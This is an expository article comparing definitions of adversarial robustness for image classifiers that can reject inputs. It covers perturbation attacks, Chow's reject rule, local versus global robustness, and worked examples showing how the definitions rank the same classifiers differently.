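# Definitions of adversarial robustness for classifiers that can reject inputs

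## Adversarial examples and classifiers that can decline to answer

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to keep giving correct answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to the inputs. Most research concerns classifiers that must always pick a class. A classifier with a reject option can also return "no label" (⊥). Returning ⊥ on an altered image avoids a wrong answer but doesn't give the correct one, which makes the word "robust" ambiguous. Researchers have defined it in different ways, and the same classifier can be robust under one definition but not another.

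### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. If the input is an image, x is a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Every possible image is then a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the surface where two regions meet is the decision boundary.

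Nearly all points in the space look like television static. The images that a task produces, such as photographs of animals or scans of handwriting, are called natural inputs, and the set of them is the support of the data distribution. Ordinary accuracy is measured only on natural inputs, so it doesn't test the values that the classifier f takes at all other points.

Adversarial examples usually lie among these unchecked points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the standard definition. For an input x with true label y, an adversarial example is a point x′ = x + δ such that δ has size at most ε, called the radius, and f(x′) ≠ y. Geometrically, the attacker pushes x a short way across the decision boundary while a person looking at the image sees no difference.

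The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They changed the pixel values of a picture by amounts too small to see, and GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels photographs, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon" (recounted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

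Their recipe, the fast gradient sign method, needs one pass through the network. The attacker starts from the loss J, a number that is large when the network's answer is badly wrong. For each pixel value, the attacker computes whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Every value then moves by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

It is a little surprising that this works with such a small ε. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with a linear model, in which a class score is a weighted sum of n pixel values. If the weights have average size m, and each pixel moves by ε in the direction of its own weight's sign, the score changes by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, the score moves by 0.1 for 100 pixel values, which may not matter, but by 100 for 100,000 values, even though each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases. Goodfellow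 and colleagues argued that common neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and they cited the success of their simple attack as evidence.

### How far apart two images are

All of this depends on what counts as a small change, and two measures are in common use. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. An ℓ∞ limit allows an attacker to change every pixel a little, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change but allows most of it to be concentrated in one spot.

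Radii in this literature are often written as fractions such as 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). Researchers commonly rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 1/255. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker change each original value by up to 8. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can fall only to 0 because the attacker must produce a valid image.

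The choice of distance can reverse which of two changes is the larger. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and alter it in two ways:

| Change to the image | ℓ∞ distance from the original | ℓ2 distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first altered image is much closer to the original than the second in ℓ∞ distance, but farther away in ℓ2 distance. A claim of robustness "at radius 1.5" is therefore meaningless unless the distance is specified. With ℓ2, the claim covers the second change but not the first. With ℓ∞, it would cover every possible image, because no pixel value can change by more than 1, and no useful classifier could satisfy it. Zhao therefore treats both the distance and the radius as part of the robustness specification, and adds that neither distance is a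 perfect model of what people see.

The size of ε also has to be read against the scale of the pixel values. In the panda case ε was 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be about 0.004. A change that is tiny for one dataset can also be large for another. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, or roughly 64 steps out of 255. They argued that this was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and people still read the altered digits without difficulty. The distance between natural images of different classes limits how large ε can be.

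### The reject option

Classifiers that can decline to answer are decades older than adversarial examples. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, was working on machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some misreadings unavoidable. Chow's design (reprinted in Agrawala's 1977 anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*) had one channel for each character and a "rejection channel". The machine compared the outputs of all the channels and declined to read the character if the rejection channel came out best. Chow assigned the largest loss to a misreading, a smaller one to a rejection and the smallest to a correct reading, then derived the rule that minimizes the average loss.

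Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label a loss of 0 and a rejection a loss of c. If the most probable label has probability p, then answering has an expected loss of 1 − p and rejecting has a loss of c, so the classifier should answer when p > 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses c = 0.2 as its example. The classifier then gives a label only when that label's probability exceeds 0.8, so it answers whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

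Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), quantifies the tradeoff between errors and rejections. A stricter rule prevents some errors, but it also rejects some inputs that would have been classified correctly. Chow proved that when the rule is tightened slightly from any setting, the fraction of newly rejected inputs that would have been errors is c. Suppose c is 0.2 and the operator tightens the rule just enough to reject another 100 borderline characters. About 20 of them would have been misread, and the other 80 or so would have been read correctly but now need a person to handle them. Chow also showed that under the optimal rule the overall error rate never exceeds c.

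These are strong guarantees, but they hold on average over inputs that arrive by chance from a distribution the designer knows. Before deriving anything in the 1970 paper (also reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*), Chow relies on this assumption to remove every input whose probability density is zero. This is harmless for a cheque reader, because smudges come from the printing process and inputs of probability zero never turn up, but an attacker can construct one. Goodfellow and colleagues compared modern classifiers to a "Potemkin village" for much the same reason, because they do well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution.

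*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), describes a classifier that can decline to answer as a function that outputs either an ordinary label or a special rejection symbol, ⊥. The simpler of the two usual ways to build one is to set a confidence threshold. A trained network gives every label a score, the highest score serves as its confidence, and the system returns ⊥ when the confidence falls below a fixed level. An engineer can add a threshold to an existing classifier, but it can only be as good as the confidence measure.

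The other way is to add an output class, so that the network learns a score for "reject" alongside the scores for the real labels and returns ⊥ when the reject score is the highest. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces the threshold method to Chow and the extra-label method to work from 2020. Hendrickx and colleagues point out that building rejection into the model lets training adjust the classifier and the rejector together, but requires more knowledge of the model and possibly a new learning algorithm. The definitions of robustness are the same for both methods, since each produces a function with one additional value.

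Neither construction protects a classifier by itself. In the MNIST experiment at ε = 0.25, one of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. An average that high means that at most 12% of the wrong labels had a confidence of 0.8 or less. A threshold at 0.8 would therefore have let through at least 88% of the mislabelled digits, even though the attack was not designed to get past a threshold.

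A classifier can also reject inputs that look unfamiliar. Hendrickx and colleagues separate ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot determine the right answer, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything in the training data, and they list adversarial examples under novelty. Adversarial examples fit that category awkwardly because they are very close to natural images in pixel distance, so a novelty detector has to rely on something else to detect them.

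### Coverage and error on accepted inputs

Two numbers normally describe a classifier that can reject inputs. Coverage is the share of natural inputs that it accepts, meaning that it returns a label rather than ⊥. The error on accepted inputs is the share of those labels that are wrong. The two should be considered together because a classifier can lower its error by answering only the easiest cases.

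Suppose two classifiers give identical outputs on 1,000 natural test images, accepting 900 and mislabelling 9 of those. Both have 90% coverage and a 1% error rate on accepted inputs. Now an attacker alters each of the 891 correctly labelled images by at most 8/255 in ℓ∞. The first classifier returns ⊥ on all 891 altered images, while the second mislabels them all. Their coverage and error figures are still identical, because both are measured on the unaltered images.

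Acceptance rate and error on accepted inputs are not enough to compare classifiers, even when both are computed on altered images. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 altered images to each of two classifiers. The first rejects 990 and mislabels the remaining 10, so it accepts 1% of the images and its error on accepted inputs is 100%. The second accepts all 1,000 and mislabels 500, for an error of 50%. The first classifier's error is twice as high, although it gave only 10 wrong labels compared with the second's 500. Which classifier is preferable depends on how harmful the 990 rejections are, and neither percentage measures that.

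### Two questions that separate the definitions

Strict definitions of robustness count rejecting an altered input as a failure, while others require only that no altered input gets a wrong label. For Chow's machines, rejection would count as a success, since a rejected document went to a rescan or to manual inspection. But a camera that reads road signs for a moving car can't refer the sign to a person, and an attacker who can force a ⊥ at will has already done some damage. The small size of the change is another reason to count rejection as a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that if every pixel changes by less than the precision of the image format, a classifier has no rational ground for responding differently. Returning ⊥ instead of "panda" is a different response.

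The definitions also differ in where robustness must hold. Local definitions cover only the surroundings of given inputs, in practice the images in a test set. The usual measure of robust performance is local; Zhao describes the aim as stability around typical data and not necessarily throughout the whole space. Global definitions apply to every pair of accepted inputs, natural or not. Without a reject option, no classifier that uses at least two labels can meet a global requirement. It has a decision boundary, and however small ε is, some two points within ε of each other lie on opposite sides and get different labels. A band wider than ε along the boundary, where the classifier outputs ⊥, removes the conflict. It is much less clear whether such a band is needed far from any natural image, which depends on whether a check around known inputs can miss an adversarial example.

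## The definitions compared on one example

Suppose every input is a single number. Natural inputs of class A lie between 0 and 1, natural inputs of class B lie between 3 and 4, and the task produces nothing else. The class separation s, meaning the smallest distance between two natural inputs of different classes, is therefore 2. Consider three classifiers:

- Classifier 1 never rejects. It answers A below 2 and B from 2 upwards.
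- Classifier 2 answers A up to 1.5 and B from 2.5, and returns ⊥ in between.
- Classifier 3 answers A from 0 to 1 and B from 3 to 4, and returns ⊥ everywhere else.

All three accept every natural input and label it correctly, so ordinary testing can't tell them apart. They differ only on inputs that the task never produces. To compare them, it helps to find the limiting radius under each definition, meaning the radius below which the classifier satisfies the definition and above which it doesn't. (What happens exactly at the limit depends on which answer the endpoints get, and nothing below turns on it.)

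### Robustness around natural inputs

Write f(x) for the classifier's answer on x and d(x, x′) for the distance between two inputs. Strict local robustness at x with radius ε requires:

f(x) ≠ ⊥, and f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

This definition requires the classifier to accept x and give every input within ε of x the same label as x, so returning ⊥ for any of those inputs is a failure. *Reluplex* (2017), which presents a program for proving properties of neural networks, uses this condition for networks that can't reject inputs, so the part about ⊥ is unnecessary there.

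The condition compares the classifier only with itself. A network that labels a panda "gibbon", and does the same for every nearby picture, is locally robust at the panda. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, therefore measure the share of natural inputs on which a classifier is both robust and correct, which they call astuteness. The more common measure is an error rate, the robust risk:

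robust risk at ε = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

Here x is a random natural input with true label y, E is the average over such inputs, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The robust risk is the share of natural inputs for which an attacker can make f return something other than y. This includes ⊥, because ⊥ ≠ y, so the formula counts a rejection as an error.

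On the line, the natural inputs most at risk are 1 and 3, at the edges of the gap. The example is symmetric, so we can start from 1. Classifier 1 first gives a different answer at 2, a distance of 1. Classifier 2 starts rejecting at 1.5, so its limiting radius is 0.5. Classifier 3 rejects inputs just above 1, so its limiting radius is 0.

Now let rejection count as a success. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines the robust risk with detection:

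robust risk with detection at ε = E[ max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ]

The formula requires the classifier to give the natural input x its correct label, but allows it to give an altered input x′ either that label or ⊥. An attacker starting from 1 now has to reach an input that the classifier labels B. The nearest such input is at 2 for Classifier 1, 2.5 for Classifier 2 and 3 for Classifier 3, so the limiting radii are 1, 1.5 and 2. Classifier 3 had the smallest radius under the strict definition and has the largest here, although its outputs are the same.

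In general, a classifier that rejects a band of width w centred on 2 has a strict radius of 1 − w/2 and a radius with rejection allowed of 1 + w/2. The two radii always sum to 2, the class separation, so widening the band lowers the first by as much as it raises the second.

Both radii are bounded if the classifier must label all natural inputs correctly. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that if a classifier is strictly robust with radius ε at two inputs and gives them different labels, those inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would lie within ε of both and would need both labels. The strict radius therefore can't exceed s/2, which is 1 here, and Classifier 1 achieves it.

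If rejection is allowed, the classifier can output ⊥ at the halfway point. The radius reaches its limit only when an attacker starting from a natural input of class A can reach a natural input of class B, which must keep its own label. This happens at radius s, which is 2 in this example, and Classifier 3 achieves that limit. Allowing rejection therefore at most doubles the radius that the data permit.

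### Robustness over the whole input space

Global definitions drop the natural inputs from the formula and compare all pairs of inputs. Without a reject option, the requirement is:

f(x₁) = f(x₂) for all x₁, x₂ with d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε

Any decision boundary breaks this requirement, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) both point out. Classifier 1 fails at every radius because its answer switches at 2. The other two classifiers also fail if ⊥ is treated as one more label, because their answers change at the edges of the rejected region.

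Leino and colleagues repair the definition by giving ⊥ a special role. Their global robustness requires:

f(x₁) = f(x₂), or f(x₁) = ⊥, or f(x₂) = ⊥, for all x₁, x₂ with d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε

This definition requires that no two accepted inputs within ε of each other get different labels. The limiting radius is the width of the narrowest rejected gap between regions with different labels. Classifier 1 has no gap, so its radius is 0. Classifier 2's gap runs from 1.5 to 2.5, so its radius is 1, and Classifier 3's runs from 1 to 3, so its radius is 2.

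| Definition | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict local | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Local, rejection allowed | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Global, without rejection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Global with ⊥ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking the classifiers by strict local radius puts Classifier 1 first and Classifier 3 last. Both definitions that allow ⊥ give the opposite order.

For classifiers that reject by a confidence threshold τ, Athavale and colleagues give a symmetric global condition that requires two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label if the confidence exceeds τ at both. This is the Leino definition for a classifier that returns ⊥ whenever its confidence is τ or lower. An older, asymmetric version requires the same label if the confidence exceeds τ at either input. Under that version, if a network is confident that x is a dog, it may not label any input within ε of x a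 cat, even with low confidence.

A network can satisfy the symmetric version and fail the asymmetric one. Athavale and colleagues construct an example that takes a single number as input and assigns class 1 to negative numbers and class 0 to all others. Its confidence reaches 75% only at a distance of about 1.1 from zero, so confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the network therefore satisfies the symmetric version. It fails the asymmetric one because the input 1.1 gets class 0 with high confidence while −0.4, which is 1.5 away, gets class 1 with low confidence. However, any network that satisfies the asymmetric version also satisfies the symmetric version at the same threshold or any higher one.

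### Global robustness as a bounded change of output

*Reluplex* used the phrase "global adversarial robustness" before Leino and colleagues did, for a condition that involves no labels at all. A network computes a score for each label. Let C(x, ℓ) be the score of label ℓ on input x. The condition is:

|C(x₁, ℓ) − C(x₂, ℓ)| ≤ β for every label ℓ and all x₁, x₂ with d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ε

Under the global definition, a small change in the input may change each score by at most β. (The original papers use δ for the radius and ε for the bound on the scores, which is easy to confuse with the usual notation.) In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) give two reasons for preferring this definition to the local one. First, it covers a whole region with one pair of numbers. A local check covers one input at a time and needs a suitable radius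 for each, because an input near a boundary can't be expected to tolerate as much change as one far from it. Second, the global definition works for inputs on a boundary, because it requires neighbouring inputs to get similar scores but not necessarily identical labels.

The three classifiers so far have labels but no scores, so the condition doesn't yet apply to them. Suppose Classifier 1's score for B is 0 up to the input 1 and rises linearly to 1 at the input 3, and its score for A is 1 minus its score for B. The scores are equal at 2, where the label switches. Two inputs that are ε apart differ by at most ε/2 in either score, so the condition holds with β = ε/2. The inputs 1.9 and 2.1 get different labels, but they still satisfy the condition because their scores for B, 0.45 and 0.55, differ by only 0.1.

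If the score of B instead rises from 0 to 1 between 1.99 and 2.01, every label stays the same, but two inputs 0.02 apart can have scores of 0 and 1. Requiring a bounded output change therefore distinguishes between classifiers that give identical answers everywhere, which none of the label-based definitions can do.

A classifier with bounded scores is globally robust with ⊥ at radius ε if it answers only when its top score leads every other score by more than β. Suppose it accepted x₁ as A and x₂ as B, with the two inputs no more than ε apart. Then A's lead over B would fall from above β at x₁ to below −β at x₂, a drop of more than 2β. But each score changes by at most β between the two inputs, so the lead can't change by more than 2β, and no such pair exists. With the straight-line scores and ε = 1, β is 0.5 and the rule rejects exactly the inputs from 1.5 to 2.5, which turns Classifier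 1 into Classifier 2 (apart from the endpoints).

The bounded-change definition is still used, particularly for networks that control machines. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention an adaptive cruise control system, whose actions shouldn't change drastically when the conditions around the car are similar. A controller like this doesn't output classes, and it isn't obvious what ⊥ would mean for it.

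Two papers that both report "global robustness" may therefore be reporting different properties. In *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) compare the Reluplex and Leino versions and conclude that there is no agreed definition. They also found the term used for statistics about local radii over many test inputs, which summarize local checks and do not cover the rest of the input space.

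### Which definitions imply which

Most of the implications between these definitions hold only under an extra condition. The last column gives a classifier for which the implication fails when that condition is missing.

| A classifier with this property | also has this one | if | Counterexample otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict local at x, radius ε | Local with rejection allowed at x, radius ε | it labels x correctly | "Always A", at x = 3 |
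| Local with rejection allowed at x, radius ε | Strict local at x, radius ε | it rejects nothing within ε of x | Classifier 3, at x = 1 |
| Global with ⊥, radius ε | Local with rejection allowed at x, radius ε | it labels x correctly | "Always ⊥" |
| Local with rejection allowed at every natural input, radius ε | Global with ⊥, radius ε | it accepts only natural inputs | Classifier 1 |
| Scores change by at most β within ε | Global with ⊥, radius ε | it rejects unless the top score leads by more than β | Classifier 1 with straight-line scores |

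Strict local robustness at the natural inputs and global robustness with ⊥ don't imply each other at any given radius. Classifier 1 has a radius of 1 under the first definition and 0 under the second, and Classifier 3 has radii of 0 and 2.

The third and fourth rows of the table matter most for what follows. Global robustness with ⊥ requires that, for every accepted input, each neighbour within ε gets the same label or ⊥. Local robustness with rejection allowed requires this only for natural inputs, and also requires their labels to be correct. If a classifier is correct on natural inputs, the two definitions can therefore disagree only because of inputs that it accepts but the task never produces. At a radius of 1.2, Classifier 2 satisfies only the local definition. No attacker starting from a natural input can get a wrong label, but the inputs 1.5 and 2.5 are only 1 apart and get different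 labels. Whether this matters depends on whether an attacker can start from 1.5.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) proves that a globally robust classifier produces only robust sequences of decisions, but that a robust sequence doesn't show that the classifier is globally robust. The paper works with bounds on how much decisions may differ, and the argument carries over to labels. For example, a log of Classifier 1's answers on natural inputs would contain no two differently labelled inputs less than 2 apart, even though the classifier's global radius is 0.

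A classifier without a reject option can also be made globally robust with radius ε by returning its label only on inputs where it is strictly locally robust with radius ε/2. Leino and colleagues point out that, in operation, their global definition describes only this construction. It works because the midpoint of any two accepted inputs within ε of each other lies within ε/2 of both. The midpoint shares a label with each input, so the two labels must agree. Applied to Classifier 1 with ε = 1, the construction rejects everything within 0.5 of the switch at 2 and produces Classifier 2. With ε = 2, it rejects the whole gap, as Classifier 3 does. Tramèr proves that a similar factor of two separates rejecting altered inputs from classifying them.

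### Trivial solutions and how to block them

A classifier that always answers A satisfies every definition that compares f's outputs only with each other. It is strictly locally robust at any radius, globally robust with or without ⊥, and if its scores are constant, its output change is zero. But it mislabels half the natural inputs in the example if the classes are equally common. Astuteness and both risk formulas rule it out because they compare f(x′) with the true label y, and so require correct labels on natural inputs.

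Bounded output change also has a trivial solution. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 makes β 1,000 times smaller without changing the labels. A value of β is therefore informative only relative to the gaps between the scores.

"Always ⊥" is globally robust at every radius and never gives a wrong label. Leino and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on training that rewards accuracy as well as robustness, so that ideally the classifier rejects only inputs unlike the data. Tramèr's formula excludes this solution directly. Rejecting a natural input gives f(x) ≠ y, which counts as an error, so "Always ⊥" has a robust risk with detection of 100%.

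*AbstainGNN* (2026), a paper on classifying graphs with the option to abstain, sorts the general remedies into two groups. Cost-based methods assign a fixed cost to each rejection, while coverage-based methods fix the coverage and look for the best performance on the accepted inputs. *ATRO* (2020), a method for training two-label classifiers that can reject under attack, uses the same costs as Chow's rule and keeps the rejection cost c between 0 and 1/2. At c = 0 the classifier can reject every input without penalty. At c = 1/2 or above, rejecting cannot lower the expected cost, because the more probable of two labels is wrong at most half the time.

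Coverage matters even for nontrivial classifiers. Consider a classifier that accepts only the inputs from 0 to 0.5 and from 3.5 to 4. Its global radius is 3, which is larger than the class separation and any global radius Classifier 3 can achieve. But it achieves this by rejecting half of each class, so global radius without coverage is a poor measure of how useful a classifier is.

Free rejection can also spoil an experiment that measures something other than wrong labels. *Robust Privacy* (2026) tests whether a robust classifier leaks less private information to attackers who query it. In its tests of two such attacks, the classifier always had to return a label, so that an attack couldn't fail merely because the classifier rejected the input.

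### Whether rejecting a tiny change should be free

None of these remedies affects Classifier 3. It labels every natural input correctly, has full coverage and achieves the largest possible radius with rejection allowed. But it rejects 1.001, which an attacker can produce by changing a natural input by 0.001.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object to definitions that allow this. In their example, a self-driving system rejects a slightly altered "speed limit 60" sign, so it may not know how to react and a person has to step in. They don't dispute that abstaining is often much safer than a wrong decision in such a car, but they argue that it can still cause problems. Real classifiers can resemble Classifier 3. They report that CCAT, a defence that rejects inputs when its confidence is low, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered handwritten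 digits, but for 99.30% of the digits they tested, it rejected at least one version altered by 0.02 or less on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.

One definition makes the loss for a rejection depend on the distance r that the attacker moved the input. This loss, L(r), never rises as r grows. It can be a step function, equal to 1 up to some fraction α₀ of the radius ε and 0 beyond that. It can also be a ramp, L(r) = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls from 1 at the natural input to 0 at the full radius, faster for a larger exponent t. The loss for a wrong label is always 1. For each natural input, the attacker picks the alteration that gives the highest loss, and the total robust loss is the average of these losses over natural inputs.

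Since the right cost function varies between applications, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that doesn't depend on it. For each α from 0 to 1, the curve gives the share of natural inputs for which at least one of these holds:

some x′ within αε has f(x′) ≠ y, or some x″ within ε has f(x″) ∉ {y, ⊥}

The classifier must give the correct label within αε of a natural input, and may either give the correct label or reject between αε and ε. At α = 1, the curve equals the robust risk, where every rejection is an error. At α = 0, it equals Tramèr's robust risk with detection, where a rejection is an error only on the natural input itself. The curve never falls as α increases, and it is flat for a classifier that never rejects.

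In this example, ε = 1.25 and natural inputs are spread evenly over the two intervals on the line. Classifier 1 fails on natural inputs within 1.25 of the switch at 2, which are the quarter of class A above 0.75 and the matching quarter of class B. For Classifier 2, the attacker cannot reach a wrong label, so the classifier fails only where the attacker can reach the rejected band within αε. At α = 0.8, αε is 1 and the band's edge at 1.5 is within reach of any class A input above 0.5, so Classifier 2 fails on that half of class A and the matching half of class B. Classifier 3 rejects on both sides of each interval, so at α = 0.2 it fails on every natural input within 0.25 of either end, which is again half.

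| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Classifier 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Classifier 3 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Classifiers 2 and 3 perform equally well at α = 0, the only point that Tramèr's definition measures. By α = 0.4, the difference in their performance is as large as possible.

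The curve also determines the total robust loss. For a step cost, the loss is the height of the curve at α₀. Chen and colleagues prove that for a cost falling smoothly from 1 to 0, the loss is a weighted average of the heights, with more weight where the cost falls more steeply. A straight ramp (t = 1) weights all values of α equally, so the loss is the area under the curve, which is 0.25 for Classifier 1, 0.225 for Classifier 2 and 0.8 for Classifier 3. With t = 4, which penalizes rejecting large changes much less, the losses are 0.25, 0.02 and 0.46. Classifier 2 has the lowest loss under both ramps, although it comes second on every radius that separates the three.

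Chen and colleagues also prove, for two classes, how much a rejected band can gain in general. Start with a classifier that has no reject option, and reject every input within δε of its decision boundary, for some δ between 0 and 1. The height of the new classifier's curve at α is at most the robust risk of the original at the radius

ε′ = max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

Each term corresponds to one way of failing. An attacker who can move an input by αε can force a rejection only if the input starts within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. An attacker who can move it by ε can force a wrong label only if it starts within (1 − δ)ε, because it must cross both the boundary and the far half of the band. A larger δ gives more protection against wrong labels but less against forced rejections, as widening the band did on the line. The bound is tight, meaning that for some data no classifier can do better.

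In their worked case, every natural input lies at least 3ε/4 from the boundary and δ is 1/4. Classifier 1 meets the distance condition when ε = 4/3, because its nearest natural inputs are 1 away from the boundary. The new classifier rejects inputs from about 1.67 to 2.33. It labels natural inputs correctly after any change of up to ε/2 and never gives a wrong label after a change of up to ε, so its error is zero for every α up to 1/2. Classifier 1 fails on a third of the natural inputs at the same radius.

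Athavale and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that it is acceptable for an altered input to change the label as long as the new label has low confidence. If a network classifies an image as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes it answer cat with 60% confidence, a system that discards every answer below 80% never acts on the cat label. They have in mind uses where low confidence triggers a warning and a person reviews the case or makes the decision later. Rejecting a slightly altered input then takes some of that person's time, which their definition doesn't count.

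A third option is to give every rejection the same penalty. Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani (2024), in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, do this for two-class problems, citing medical diagnosis and finance as settings where abstaining does a little harm and a mistake does a lot. The loss on an input is 1 if the attacker can force a wrong label, and d, a number between 0 and 0.5, if the attacker can force only a rejection. At ε = 1.25 the average losses on the line are 0.25 for Classifier 1, 0.75d for Classifier 2 and d for Classifier 3. With d = 0.2 the averages are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.2, so Classifier 3 does better than Classifier 1, which it didn't under either ramp. With d = 0.4 they are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4, so Classifier 1, which never rejects, is the best of the three.

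A fixed penalty for rejection seems closer to the harm in Chen and colleagues' own example, because a driver who has to take over loses the same time whether the attacker changed the sign by 0.02 or by 0.3. Chen and colleagues lower the penalty for larger changes because a classifier should be able to label a slightly altered input correctly, so rejecting it is an avoidable failure, while for a large change rejection may be the best answer available. That is a sensible standard for judging a classifier, but it doesn't estimate how much a rejection harms users. An operator who knows how large that harm is can use a fixed penalty. The whole curve is more informative than either endpoint for comparing classifiers before anyone knows where they will run.

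## Proofs that robustness around known inputs is not enough

Most published robustness figures come from local checks around the images in a test set. A classifier is adversary-free at radius ε if it labels every natural input correctly and gives no wrong label to any input within ε of a natural input, though it may reject altered inputs by returning ⊥. Several papers each supply part of the argument that local robustness is not enough to meet this definition. They don't all prove the same thing, and some are about classifiers that never reject.

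### Points that are robust at no radius

Yacine Izza and Joao Marques-Silva prove in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* that strict local robustness can't hold at every input if a classifier has no reject option, takes real-valued inputs and uses at least two labels. Such a classifier has at least one input where it fails the definition at every radius, however small.

The proof repeatedly halves a line segment between two inputs with different labels. The midpoint's label differs from that of at least one end, so at least one half also has ends with different labels. Keeping such a half at each step produces segments that shrink towards a single point z. For any ε, some segment lies entirely within ε of z. Its two ends have different labels, so at least one of them differs from the label of z, and robustness fails at z for radius ε.

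This argument holds however the classifier was built or trained. It does require the segment to stay inside the input space. This is true for images with pixel values from 0 to 1, because a blend of two images is also an image. For other input spaces, it is enough that the space is connected, meaning that it can't be split into two non-empty open sets. If every input had its own radius within which the label stayed the same, the inputs labelled A would form one open set and all the others a second.

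*Robust Classification in ML* (Pichler and Tagliaferri, 2026) builds a formal logic on this reading. A classification is robust at a point if it holds throughout some open neighbourhood of that point, and a point is borderline if every open neighbourhood of it contains inputs classified differently. The paper's example is a handwritten 5 that a classifier might label correctly but would label a 3 after a small change.

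Izza and Marques-Silva give a numerical example with five training points. The numbers 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to class 0, and 0.7 and 1 belong to class 1. Standard software fitted a linear classifier that answers class 1 when

0.93198992x − 0.64735516 ≥ 0

which means from about 0.69459 upwards. It labels all five points correctly. The training point nearest the boundary is 0.7, about 0.0054 away, so a check at the training points certifies every radius below 0.0054. The boundary point itself gets class 1, but anything slightly below it gets class 0, so it fails at every radius.

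The fitted boundary is oddly close to 0.7. Moving it to 0.55, halfway between 0.4 and 0.7, would raise the certified radius to 0.15, but then 0.55 would be the point that fails.

Digital images aren't continuous, so Izza and Marques-Silva correct the result by requiring ε to be at least one step of the image format. If ε is below 1/255 in ℓ∞ distance, an attacker can't change an 8-bit image at all, and every classifier is trivially robust. At 1/255 the argument works again. If we move every pixel value of an image labelled "panda" one step at a time towards an image labelled "gibbon", we get there in at most 255 rounds, and two successive images on the way get different labels.

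The published version of *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* used a solver to search for such pairs in five small networks. The solver found them in three networks, even at ε = 0.001, in under a minute each. It reached a one-hour time limit on the other two, but this is not evidence that they are robust, because the theorem guarantees that the pairs exist.

Izza and Marques-Silva conclude that in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for network verification tools that tests robustness at sampled inputs, "any classifier declared local robust is guaranteed not to be so". This goes further than their proof. A tool that certifies radius 0.005 at the input 0.7 has proved robustness within that radius of 0.7, but not robustness at all inputs. Wang and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that only a constant classifier has a minimum robustness radius across all inputs, so they required robustness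 only around inputs drawn from the data distribution.

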